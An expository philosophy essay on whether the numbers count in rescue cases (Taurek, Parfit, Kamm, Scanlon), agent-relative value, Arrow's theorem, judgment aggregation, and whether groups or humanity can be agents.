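*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek 1977) raised this question with a case in which everyone stands to lose the same thing. You have a supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek denied that five deaths are worse than one, though many people think they are and that you should therefore save the five unless you have some special obligation to David.

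Taurek supposed that the drug belongs to David and that you try to persuade him to give it up. You admit that his death would be a very bad thing, but tell him that the deaths of five strangers would be far worse. David might ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek accepted that it is worse for David if he dies, and worse for each of the five if they die. But he refused to call either outcome worse without adding for whom, or for what purpose, because he thought that anyone who judges an outcome to be simply worse ought to prefer the alternative. David prefers to live, and Taurek found nothing morally deficient in that.

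Taurek also refuses to add up the losses. When five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's, just as a crowd of people with mild headaches need not contain anyone with a migraine. He is willing to compare one person's loss with another's, so measuring losses in a common unit would not answer his objection. In a fire, he would rescue five equally valuable objects before one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about the loss of a person's arm because that person will miss it, and David would miss his life as much as any of the five would miss theirs. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

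### What the other four lives add

Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* by distinguishing what David may do from what a bystander may do. David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake, a reason the bystander doesn't have. Taurek rejected this distinction and accepted that if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, a third party may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit could think of nobody else who held such a view.

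Parfit also held that it is not always a fault to prefer the worse outcome. If David would die in the better outcome, he can admit that it is better and still not want it. So we can't infer from his reluctance whether five deaths are worse than one.

We already add up pains within one life. Someone might judge fifty minor headaches worse than one migraine, although no moment contains all fifty. Parfit argued that "more suffering" means the same thing when the headaches belong to fifty people. C. S. Lewis had claimed that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain, because nobody feels the total. Parfit asked why Lewis didn't also require somebody to feel it all at once, in which case a brief agony would be as bad as a long one. "Each counts for one," Parfit wrote. "That is why more count for more." In his view, counting people doesn't treat anyone as less important than David.

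Parfit did concede that we might have to spare one person agony instead of sparing any number of people a minor pain, even though the minor pains add up to more suffering, because the urgency of a person's claim need not match the badness of the outcome. Someone who takes this view can agree that a larger total is better and still deny that we should always produce it. Parfit also saw some merit in Taurek's case for tossing a coin, which gives David a chance, but he thought the four extra lives outweighed this.

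Frances Kamm, another moral philosopher, argued without adding up losses that more deaths are worse than fewer. If Beth and Carl are two of the five, the Pareto principle implies that it is worse if both die than if only Beth does, because it is worse for Carl and no better for anyone. From an impartial standpoint, Beth's death is exactly as bad as David's. We can therefore replace Beth's death with David's in the comparison and conclude that it is worse if Beth and Carl die than if David does. Kamm conceded that this shows only which outcome is worse. Saving Beth and Carl might still be unfair to David, who would have no chance of being saved.

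Taurek can resist the second step. He said only that neither David's death nor Beth's is worse, not that they are equally bad. Someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in music may still be unable to rank them after the law firm offers an extra ten pounds a year. In the same way, adding Carl's death to Beth's need not make the loss worse than David's death. But this reply runs into difficulty when the groups overlap, as Taurek recognised in a footnote. Suppose you can save Beth, or Beth and Carl, or David. You would toss a coin between Beth and David, and between the pair and David, yet you would never choose Beth alone over the pair. If all three options are open and the coin comes down for Beth, you should surely save Carl as well. *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) argues that ignoring the numbers leads to inconsistent choices.

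T. M. Scanlon tried not to rely on the claim that one outcome is worse than another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it, and that only individuals, not groups, can object to a principle. When you can save either Beth or David, their claims balance. If Carl is with Beth and you toss a coin, he can complain that you are acting as if he weren't there. His claim breaks the tie, so you should save the pair. Michael Otsuka objected that Carl's claim defeats David's only in combination with Beth's, since alone it would only match David's. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) holds that the losses of additional people should count for something even if they don't amount to a greater loss, and notes that Scanlon and Otsuka disagree about whether this reintroduces adding up.

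Scanlon was willing to sacrifice much more total welfare than Parfit was. In his best-known example, Jones, a technician, is trapped in a television transmitter room and will be in severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts a football match. Scanlon held that we should help Jones however many people are watching. Parfit later found a problem with limiting in this way how we add up benefits. Suppose we would always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If we follow this policy once for each member of a community of just over a million people, everyone gains a year. If we had given everyone else a minute each time instead, everyone would have gained over a million minutes, or about two years. The larger total is then better for everyone. If we make the choice only once, however, nobody gains more than a minute from the larger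 total, and Jones's defenders can still insist that this makes the single choice different.

The drug case is similar. If six people don't yet know which of them will need the full dose, a rule of saving the five gives each a five in six chance of survival, while a coin toss gives each one in two. The rule therefore gives everyone better prospects, which is how Harsanyi's impartial observer would see it. But David knows he needs the full dose, so the rule gives him no chance. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, notes that people have typically argued as if the only options were saving the greater number and tossing a coin. Kamm discussed another possibility, a lottery that gives David a one in six chance and the five a five in six chance.

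### Good what, and good for whom

Taurek's question has a counterpart in a wider dispute about the word "good". In a 1956 article, Peter Geach compared "good" with "big". A red flea is red and is a flea, but a big flea is not simply big, because it is tiny beside a dog. Geach thought that to call something good, we likewise have to know what kind of thing we are judging. We can recognise a good knife because we know what knives are for, but he thought "event" was too empty a word to supply any standard. "Outcome" looks just as empty. Scanlon (2023) recalls following Paul Ziff, who held that "good" means answering to certain interests and that the context determines which. On that account, the onlooker who calls merging a good outcome may be right, but we need to know which interests the onlooker has in mind.

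Other philosophers question the idea that something can be simply good, rather than good for someone or good in some particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes Philippa Foot's 1985 argument that when people call something simply good, they often mean that it is good for somebody they haven't mentioned. Foot also thought that a benevolent person could sensibly call outcomes better or worse, but only because benevolence already aims at other people's good, so the idea of a better outcome couldn't be the foundation for the whole of morality. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that whatever is good is good in some way, such as good for Ben, good at chess or good to eat. Richard Kraut argued that we can explain our reasons for acting by what is good for people and other living things, and don't need the idea of goodness without qualification.

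If this view is right, "merging is better" is incomplete, because merging can only be better in some way, not simply better. The claim might mean that merging is better for Ben, or better for the purposes of a council that wants lower costs.

Yet some disagreements are hard to describe if we can only call things good for someone, and not simply good. *Neutral and Relative Value* (Cullity 2015) asks whether it is good or bad that some people get pleasure from violent pornography. People who give different answers contradict each other, even if they agree about how much the viewers enjoy it. Everyday speech also separates the two ideas. *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (Schroeder 2007) gives the example of a tax policy that is good for a politician's friends without being good.

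Broome avoids part of Geach's objection by arguing that we can restate every claim about what is good as a claim about what is better than what. We can say that it would be better if the river didn't flood without having a standard for good outcomes like the one we have for good knives. A critic will answer that a flood is worse for everybody, so the example doesn't show that "better" has a meaning when some people gain and others lose.

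The legal philosopher Donald Regan offered a more direct defence in a 2004 essay. He asked why Cain should care about something that is good only for his brother Abel. If the answer is that everyone has a reason to promote what is good for Abel, Regan thought, then we are really talking about something that is good without qualification and happens in Abel's life. Anyone who rejects unqualified goodness but keeps a general concern for strangers has to answer Regan's question. Taurek appeals to empathy. He wants to spare David his loss because of what it means to David. That explains why he would help David or any of the five, but it gives him no reason to save the larger group.

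### Two fathers and two rankings

We can also complete "better" without referring to anyone's well-being. Suppose a grant could benefit Jones's son Tommy by 2 or Smith's son John by 3. If value is agent-neutral, both fathers should rank the two outcomes the same way, but if it is agent-relative, they can rank them differently and both be correct. The agent-relative values in the table are based on the assumption that a benefit to a father's own son counts double.

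| | Grant to Tommy | Grant to John | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-neutral, for both fathers | 2 | 3 | John gets it |
| Relative to Jones | 4 | 3 | Tommy gets it |
| Relative to Smith | 2 | 6 | John gets it |

If value really is relative in this way, Smith should agree that Tommy's getting the grant is better relative to Jones, so the last two rows don't record differences of opinion. Cullity compares two card players facing each other, who can both be right when one describes the draw pile as being to the left and the other describes it as being to the right. Relative value also differs from benefit. Jones might lose sleep to help Tommy, and the result could be better relative to Jones while making his own life slightly worse. Fletcher's *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended* likewise separates what contributes to a person's well-being from what that person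 has reason to favour.

Sen proposed in 1982 that judgements about outcomes might depend on the position of the person making them. He asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, who loved and killed her, as from that of an uninvolved person. Such judgements could still be objective, just as it can be objectively true that Mount Everest is beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east.

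Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, doubted that the comparison with seeing a mountain from two places helps. The mountain looks different from each place because different patterns of light reach the observers. But if Tommy breaks his leg, Jones and Smith are judging the same broken leg, and nothing corresponds to the two patterns of light. Regan could understand the claim that Jones ought to care more than Smith about the leg, but he thought it differed from the claim that the injury is worse from where Jones stands.

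Regan also asked why Jones should act on the ranking relative to Jones. Jones can truly say both that the injury is terrible relative to Tommy's father and that it is less bad relative to Smith, but neither truth gives him a reason to act on one ranking rather than the other. He may reply that everybody ought to promote what is best relative to himself, but then this principle explains what he should do, rather than the value of the outcome. Regan admitted that this argument was weaker than his arguments against two other readings of Sen, and that a defender of relative value might not accept his demand for a complete explanation.

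Relative value also makes advice unreliable. Suppose Jones controls the grant and asks Smith what to do. The best outcome relative to Jones is that Tommy gets it, so Jones ought to give it to Tommy. But Smith ought to bring about what is best relative to Smith, which may mean advising Jones to give it to John. Similarly, if Ben tells Ana that merging is better, meaning better relative to him, she can agree and still vote against it. With a neutral ranking, adviser and listener have the same aim.

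Schroeder questions whether "good relative to" means anything to us before philosophers define it. We could just as easily speak of what is "orange relative to" Jones and say that Jones ought to promote as much of it as possible, but the label wouldn't explain why he should. Schroeder traces the idea to Thomas Nagel, who distinguished reasons that everyone has from reasons that only some people have, and then began to speak of two kinds of value. We can say that Jones has a special reason to help Tommy, but adding that Tommy's success is good relative to Jones may not further explain why Jones should want it.

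Cullity tries to give the phrase more content. He suggests that good things are those it is fitting to favour, and that what is fitting can depend on who is responding. It is fitting for a father to celebrate his daughter's new job in a way that would be odd for a stranger. Celebrating is still fitting for him if depression leaves him unmoved, so the value of her success relative to him doesn't depend on how he feels. Being fitting also differs from being supported by a reason, because we can have a reason to praise someone who doesn't deserve praise.

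But this account is awkward for anyone who wants to keep both relative and neutral value. Schroeder points out that if an outcome is neutrally better only when it is fitting for everyone to prefer it, it must also be better relative to each person. In the settlement, Merge could be better overall only if it were fitting for Ana to prefer it too. We could no longer answer as Parfit answered Taurek, by saying that merging is better even though Ana may properly want to continue. One could say instead that the neutrally better outcome is the one that a person with no stake should prefer. That gives "better overall" a definite standpoint, but Ana would still need a reason to adopt it.

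### If all value is relative

Even if every outcome is better or worse only relative to someone, Ana can still calculate that Merge has a total of 1.6, and she can rank outcomes by their totals if that is what matters to her.

Suppose each resident counts their own well-being in full and each neighbour's at some fraction. Ana loses 0.4 if the settlement moves from Continue to Merge, and the other two together gain 0.6, so she should favour Merge if her fraction is above two-thirds. Chloe would do best under Disband, so she should put Merge first only if her fraction is above about 0.77. Ben should put it first at any fraction up to 1. If all three care enough about each other, Merge is best relative to each of them, and they can agree on it without appealing to neutral value. If Ana's fraction is one half, Continue is better relative to her, with a value of 1.2 against 1.1 for Merge. She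 then makes no mistake in opposing Merge, even though it has the largest total.

Views differ on what determines the fraction. On a view like Sen's, Ana's position as a neighbour might require her to give Ben considerable weight, whatever she feels. On a subjectivist view, the fraction depends on what she would care about after careful reflection. If she wouldn't care about the total, she can accept that Merge has the largest total and still have no reason to choose it.

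People who care mainly about their own can still have a reason to follow a rule that raises the total. Suppose Jones and Smith can each give 2 to their own son or 3 to the other's, and each counts his own son double. Acting separately, each gives his own son 2, because he counts that as 4. If each had helped the other's son, both boys would have got 3, which is better relative to both fathers. Regan presented cases like this as a defect of relative value, but they also show why it can be worthwhile for people who don't value the total itself to agree to maximise it. Ana and Chloe, however, get nothing in return if the settlement merges, so they would have this kind of reason only if they expected to gain from later decisions under the same rule.

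The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined what happens to impartial benevolence if people's deepest values differ and no further standard decides between them. In one of his examples, you can give five units of pleasure each to Sally and Bob, or nine to Sally alone. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants it for Sally, so both prefer the second option and would still prefer it on reflection. If you think well-being consists in pleasure, you will choose the first because it produces ten units in total, even though neither Sally nor Bob wants you to.

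If you believe in unqualified goodness, you can say that you acted on a fact about what is good that Sally and Bob overlooked, but if you are a subjectivist, you can say only that Bob's pleasure matters more to you than to Bob. Carlsmith compares such an altruist to Johnny Appleseed offering apples to farmers who would prefer cherries. You could instead give people whatever they most want, but then you may have to serve the wishes of distant sadists if there are enough of them. Carlsmith thinks it less bad to accept that helping people will sometimes mean imposing your own idea of a good life on them, though he would go a long way towards helping them on their own terms.

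### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism takes a principle of choice suited to one person and applies it to a whole society, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". This is a fair description of Sidgwick's argument, which moves from combining the goods of different moments to combining the goods of different people. It fits Harsanyi's theorem less well, because Harsanyi does not assume that society is a single person who receives all the benefits. He does require the collective ranking to be as consistent as a rational individual's, a premise that Diamond rejected.

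Robert Nozick's 1974 version of the objection is that someone made to suffer for the benefit of others gets nothing that outweighs his loss, and his is the only life he has. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts imposing costs on some people without compensating them. This is a good answer to Rawls, whose own principles can demand such sacrifices from the rich, but it has less force against Nozick, who also opposed redistributive taxation.

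Another worry is that a total makes people replaceable. Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, imagines someone with two poisoning victims and enough antidote for one. She sees that the total will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is wrong with her, but denies that utilitarianism requires her attitude. On his view, each person's welfare is a distinct good, equal in importance to anyone else's, rather than a share of one good, the general happiness. We should care about each person's welfare for its own sake, so someone choosing between two victims should feel torn.

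Distinct goods can still be weighed against each other. In Chappell's example, an art lover uses one painting to smother a fire that would destroy five others, and regrets the loss of that particular painting. Taurek thought that counting people meant treating them like objects, whose values simply add up. The example suggests that even paintings needn't be valued that way. On this view, the total is a way of comparing outcomes, not a further good that Ana's loss helps to produce, and one outcome can be better than another without anyone enjoying the total.

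Chappell's reply assumes that each person's welfare gives everyone a reason to promote it, and that these reasons combine. Taurek accepted something like the first assumption but rejected the second. The reply also doesn't answer Nozick's complaint about compensation. A planner who follows Chappell will regret what happens to Ana, for her sake, but will still go ahead with the merger.

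## When a group can be said to prefer or want something

The planner who goes ahead with the merger thinks it is better overall. She might instead tell Ana that the settlement prefers it. To support that claim, she needs a rule that combines the residents' rankings, and majority voting is the obvious one to try. Ana and Chloe prefer Continue to Merge, Ana and Ben prefer Merge to Disband, and Ben and Chloe prefer Disband to Continue. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each resident's own ranking is consistent. Whichever option the settlement chooses, two of the three residents will prefer the same alternative.

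The Marquis de Condorcet discovered these majority cycles in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) begins with one that has the same structure.

### Arrow's theorem

The fault might lie with majority voting and not with the idea of a collective preference. Condorcet and his contemporaries looked for better voting methods by studying them one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good method should satisfy and asked which methods satisfy them all. He was looking for a rule that takes everyone's ranking and produces a collective ranking. In their modern form, his conditions are:

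- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a circle (social ordering).
- It respects unanimous preferences (weak Pareto).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the collective preference (non-dictatorship).
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

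Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle. A points system never produces a circle, but it violates independence. Suppose there is a fourth plan, to continue with higher water charges, and everyone ranks it last. Each option gets three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so Continue, Merge and Disband tie with six points each. If everyone instead ranks the fourth plan just below Continue, Continue still has six points, but Disband falls to five and Merge to four. Continue now wins, although nobody has changed how they rank Continue, Merge and Disband against each other.

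The settlement's rankings show why the conditions conflict. Only Ana wants Continue above Disband, only Ben wants Merge above Continue, and only Chloe wants Disband above Merge. To prevent any of them from getting their way against the other two, a rule would have to place Disband at least as high as Continue, Continue at least as high as Merge, and Merge at least as high as Disband, which makes all three equal. So unless the rule declares a three-way tie, at least one resident gets their way against the other two.

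A three-way tie doesn't help. Suppose Ben and Chloe come to prefer Continue to Disband, as Ana does, but keep all their other comparisons. By independence, Continue still ties with Merge, and Merge with Disband, so Continue must tie with Disband. But everyone now prefers Continue to Disband, so the tie breaks the Pareto condition.

Somebody must therefore win alone on at least one pair. Suppose Ana gets Continue ranked above Disband against the wishes of the other two. By independence, she wins whenever the three divide this way over Continue and Disband. Now suppose Ana ranks Continue first, Disband second and Merge third, while Ben and Chloe both rank Disband first. Everyone prefers Disband to Merge, so the group ranks Disband above Merge. It also ranks Continue above Disband, because Ana wins on that pair. The group must then rank Continue above Merge, however Ben and Chloe rank those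 two. Ana therefore also decides between Continue and Merge, and repeating the argument with other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

*Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* offers the intuitive explanation that the rules Arrow allows can't distinguish consistent voters from voters whose own preferences are circular. Imagine two people who each prefer Continue to Merge, Merge to Disband and Disband to Continue, and a third whose circle runs the other way. Counting their votes one pair at a time gives the same results as in the settlement. A circular collective preference would be no surprise among these three, but majority voting can't distinguish them from the settlement's residents, whose individual preferences are consistent.

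A "dictator" in Arrow's sense may have no power at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of the member nearest to him. Because he is in every majority, the group's preference always matches his, so he meets the definition even though he only follows others. The example works only if some combinations of preferences cannot occur. If any combination can occur, a dictator prevails even when everybody else disagrees.

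The proof also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings. Arrow thought that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. But if gains and losses can be compared between people, adding utilities satisfies close counterparts of all five conditions. It works for any utilities, never ranks options in a circle, respects unanimity, has no dictator and compares two options only by the utilities they give people. On the settlement's original figures, it puts Merge first. Anyone who uses this method to claim that "the settlement prefers Merge" has to defend the common unit, and asking the residents how they rank the options is no longer enough to support the claim.

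### Whether a society needs a consistent preference

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow's requirement that a society's preferences be consistent. We expect consistency of a person because a person chooses, but Buchanan saw no reason to expect it of a society, which is not a person. He wrote that voting and markets rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He had complained in 1949 that terms such as "social utility" were too vague to guide policy (cited in Essential Scholars, *The "Organismic" versus the Individualistic Conception of Collective Choice*, 2023). In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that ranking a group's decisions against a single social goal makes sense only if we think of the group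 as an organism.

Buchanan even thought that cycles could be good. If today's majority can lose to a different one tomorrow, no group has to fear permanent defeat. If Ana and Chloe choose Continue this year, Ben still has a chance to reverse that decision later, because he and Chloe both prefer Disband.

Arrow answered in 1963 with a reason for consistency that doesn't treat society as a person. Without consistency, the result can depend on the order in which people consider the options. If the residents vote first between Continue and Merge, then between the winner and Disband, Disband wins. If they start with Merge and Disband, Continue wins. If they start with Continue and Disband, Merge wins. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three results without anyone changing their vote.

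This is a better reason, but it supports less than Arrow's condition requires. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that the result can be independent of the order of voting even if collective indifference is not transitive, as long as strict collective preference is. But Allan Gibbard had already found that such rules, if they meet Arrow's other conditions, always create an oligarchy. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any of them prefers the reverse. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are all oligarchs, the order of voting no longer matters, but each can block any group preference that goes against their own, so the rule ranks none of the three options above another and doesn't help them choose.

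Buchanan's view still has followers, including a writer on Econlib who accepts that neither markets nor democracy combines people's preferences into a coherent ranking and asks why anyone should mind. According to The New York Review of Books, Robert Nozick went further and argued that only individuals, not societies, make choices.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) included among the problems of social choice theory both when majority rule gives consistent decisions and how we can judge how well a society as a whole is doing. In a 1995 address, he had agreed with Buchanan that a procedure for making decisions need not behave as if it had preferences of its own. But a person makes the judgement that one state of society is better than another, and we can reasonably expect that person not to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Sen also proved a version of Arrow's theorem that places no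 consistency requirement on the group's choices, so giving up the collective ranking does not by itself remove the difficulty.

Sen's distinction is convincing, and it limits Buchanan's objection. Someone who says the settlement would be better off merged is judging the residents' lives for herself, and she would be making a mistake if her rankings went in a circle. An onlooker who says the settlement prefers to merge is reporting a preference that, as far as the residents' votes show, nobody has.

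### Is there a will of the people?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used Arrow's theorem to argue against a popular idea of democracy, that elections reveal the will of the people and governments should carry it out. Riker argued that an election result depends on the voting method and on who controls the agenda as well as on what people want, so we can't infer the will of the people from it. In his view, voting can reliably do no more than let people remove their rulers.

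Part of his argument doesn't depend on cycles. Suppose a neighbouring settlement has nine households. Four rank Continue first, Merge second and Disband third. Three rank Disband first, Merge second and Continue third. Two rank Merge first, Disband second and Continue third. If the option with the most first places wins, Continue wins. If the top two options go to a second round, Disband beats Continue by five votes to four. If every option faces every other one, Merge wins, beating Continue by five to four and Disband by six to three. These three respectable methods give different winners, even though nobody has voted strategically and there is no cycle.

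Riker also claimed to find cycles in real politics, including in the disputes over slavery before the American Civil War. Gerry Mackie contested these claims in *Democracy Defended* (2003). *Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn 2015) describes Mackie's book as trying to show that virtually every published example of such a cycle is mistaken, and as attacking the conditions of Arrow's theorem. A legislator votes on only a few possible pairs of options, so historians have to infer the rest of his ranking, and Mackie argued that Riker had inferred wrongly.

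If Mackie is right, one option can usually beat each of the others in a majority vote, and a democrat can point to that option as what the group prefers. Among the nine households that option is Merge, which seems a better candidate than Continue, the option most households put last. But Mackie's evidence can't establish that a particular group has a majority winner. Ana, Ben and Chloe don't have one, however rare their situation may be. When a group does have one, we can report it without mentioning a collective will. For the households, we can say that a majority prefers Merge to each alternative. Saying "the people want Merge" adds only the suggestion that the four households who would rather continue also want to merge.

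### When consistent people reach inconsistent judgements

A group that acts also needs views about facts, and these can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the settlement will build a footbridge only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Safe | Affordable | Safe and affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

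Each resident's views are consistent, but the majority view is that the bridge is safe, that it is affordable, and that it isn't both.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts. Three judges might have to find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of them can hold that there was a valid contract, and a different two that his conduct would have broken it, while two hold that he isn't liable. Philip Pettit saw that any group deciding logically connected questions can face the same problem, and called it the discursive dilemma.

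List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three workers have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. One thinks the danger isn't serious, another that the guard wouldn't work, and the third that the loss would be too great. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so if those votes decide, the workers will buy the guard even though all three oppose it.

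List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another uniform method doesn't help. Suppose a method works for every consistent set of individual views, counts everyone equally, and gives claims with the same supporters the same verdict. The group judgements it produces can't always be complete, consistent and closed under logic. Judgements are complete if the group accepts every claim or its negation, and closed under logic if the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

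The proof for the footbridge starts from the fact that the method treats all people alike and all claims alike, so whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on how many people support it. "Safe", "affordable" and "not both" each have two supporters. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group rejects "not both", so to be complete it must accept "safe and affordable", and therefore "safe". But "safe" has only two supporters, so accepting it contradicts the assumption that two are not enough.

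Philosophers and economists have since proved many related theorems. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) presents three versions of the theorem specialists now consider central. Another article titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares List and Pettit's result with Arrow's, which doesn't apply directly to connected judgements.

List and Pettit describe how groups still manage to hold consistent views. The residents can let the votes on safety and cost decide, in which case the settlement builds the bridge even though Ben and Chloe think it shouldn't. They can also authorise a chairperson to decide when the votes conflict, or accept only claims with very wide support. With three questions, requiring support from more than two-thirds of the voters rules out contradictions, but in a group of three this means everybody. No view on the footbridge has that much support, so the settlement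 would have no view about it.

Discussion sometimes removes the problem. Suppose we can line people up so that, on every claim, those who accept it stand at one end and those who reject it at the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees on every claim with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. We cannot line up Ana, Ben and Chloe this way for the footbridge, but if discussion persuaded Chloe that the bridge was safe, the majority views would be consistent.

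Everyone can agree to decide on the basis of premises and still disagree about which claims are premises. Ana may think the council should settle safety and cost first and then draw the conclusion. Ben may be more confident that the bridge is a bad idea than that it's safe, and so reason backwards from the conclusion. List and Pettit find no independent way to tell whether Ana or Ben is right.

### What makes a group an agent

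A crowd can ignore its contradictions because nobody expects it to resolve them, but Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group that declares purposes can't. List and Pettit imagine a party that decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, its members vote on whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose the cuts, but if the party follows all three majorities, its promises will be inconsistent. It needs to give up at least one of these positions for voters and members to know what it will do.

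Pettit concludes that such groups must apply the standards of reason to the group's views as a whole, not only to each member's. To remain consistent, a group agent must sometimes reject what most of its members believe. If the council goes by the premises, it holds that the footbridge is safe and affordable, signs a contract and defends the decision in public, although two of its three members believe the bridge isn't both. "The council believes the bridge is safe and affordable" is then true, but we can't verify it by counting the members who agree.

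In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit apply the same test to agents of every kind. An agent must have beliefs and aims, or something that plays the same role, and act on them without too much inconsistency. A human being uses a brain to meet these conditions, while a company uses meetings, records and employees.

In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) discusses a more practical set of conditions from Pettit and David Schweikard. Members must jointly adopt goals and a way of choosing new ones, settle on judgements to guide their actions and a way of developing these, and decide who will act on each occasion. Lawford-Smith thinks this requires too much joint action. One organiser can set compatible goals and a procedure for assigning roles, provided that at least two people intend to let these guide their decisions and somebody assigns the roles. Many companies and armies must have begun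 this way.

A sceptic can question how much the group's "beliefs" explain. If Ben knows that the votes on safety and cost will decide whether the bridge is built, he can stop it by voting that it is unsafe, although he thinks it is safe. The council's view that the bridge is unsafe will then come from Ben's tactics rather than from anything it learned about the bridge. To predict what the council will do next, we should ask what its members want, and we should be careful about treating its official view as evidence. But that view can still have effects that Ben's private opinion doesn't, because employees and contractors act on it.

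Suppose the settlement with the majority cycle has a council, whose rules require a vote between Continue and Disband before any vote on Merge. Disband wins the first vote and Merge the second, and the council hires a surveyor and opens talks with the neighbours. By List and Pettit's conditions, the settlement now has merging as its goal, and the onlooker who said that it wanted to merge is right. But if the council had voted between Merge and Disband first, the settlement's goal would have been to continue. So we can infer little from the goal about which option suits the residents best, and Ana and Chloe can consistently say that the settlement wants to merge and that most of its residents would rather continue.

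### Whether humanity is an agent

Humanity has no council to decide for it, and the philosopher Ord admits in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* that it "is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply, compete with one another and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he says this is true of all collective agents and doesn't stop us from talking about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He therefore recommends taking the perspective of humanity as a whole, including the hundred billion people who came before us and everyone yet to be born. He compares humanity to an adolescent because it is about 200,000 years old, while a typical species survives for around a million, and because its strength is growing faster than its prudence.

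The comparison with a company is limited in an important way, because a company has directors who can settle on one position and commit the firm to it even if shareholders disagree as much as nations do, and humanity has no equivalent. On List and Pettit's account, a group whose members disagree can be a coherent agent only if it has a way to deal with the disagreement. Including past and future people makes this harder, because the dead and the unborn can't take part in any procedure. The objection doesn't defeat Ord's main purpose, though, which is to ask what we could accomplish if we acted together. We can ask that about people who have no common goal yet.

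Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, makes the stronger claim that a civilisation can show collective agency. He starts from Ord's description of humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", with virtues and vices of its own. Sandberg defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure, highly coordinated across time and space, that changes its environment for systematic, long-lasting reasons. His example is the growth of environmental protection. Scientists noticed dangers, activists and intellectuals publicised them, and governments and international organisations deliberated and responded with laws and treaties. The understanding that led to these laws and treaties was spread across many people and institutions.

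Sandberg argues that individual ideas can change the whole course of events. His example is the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where a particular group of people set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and chance events influenced the outcome. He is replying to the objection that humanity has no choice to make because history on this scale follows general laws, much as the pressure of a gas follows from the movements of its molecules regardless of what any single molecule does. He also argues that institutions make large-scale behaviour orderly, so history is more than a jumble of individual acts.

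These replies remove an obstacle to collective agency but don't show that a group has it. A market is also orderly and open to new ideas, but Sandberg says it doesn't reflect on what it does. He thinks autonomy requires control through rational reflection, and he calls humanity's present capacity for this "questionable" because there is no authority above the states. He thinks humanity has only a little autonomy as a group agent, though far more than a few centuries ago, and that it may gain more.

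The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of his examples of global coordination, come close to satisfying Pettit and Schweikard's conditions. They shared the goal of phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They meet regularly to review the evidence and tighten the limits, and each government is responsible for applying them at home. But the agent here is a group of governments with a single task, so its existence doesn't give everyone alive a common agent with aims for the future of the species.

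### Abilities and obligations without an agent

People often say that humanity must halt climate change or end poverty, which seems to treat humanity as something that can act. Lawford-Smith asks who "we" are in such statements. Sometimes the statements are shorthand for a claim about each person. When a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains, "the customers should not complain" means that each customer should not complain. If every donation buys more mosquito nets, "the global community should donate" can mean that each person should donate.

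Most large problems are not like this. Lawford-Smith imagines that you and two friends come across a car that will start only if all three of you push. Your friends dislike the driver and refuse to help. It would be good if the three of you pushed, but you have no duty to push uselessly on your own. At most, you ought to push if the others will. She argues that the three of you can't have a duty as a group either, because a duty must be something its holder can do, and an unorganised group can't do anything, since it isn't an agent. She thinks we should instead become readier to respond to one another, or form groups that can act.

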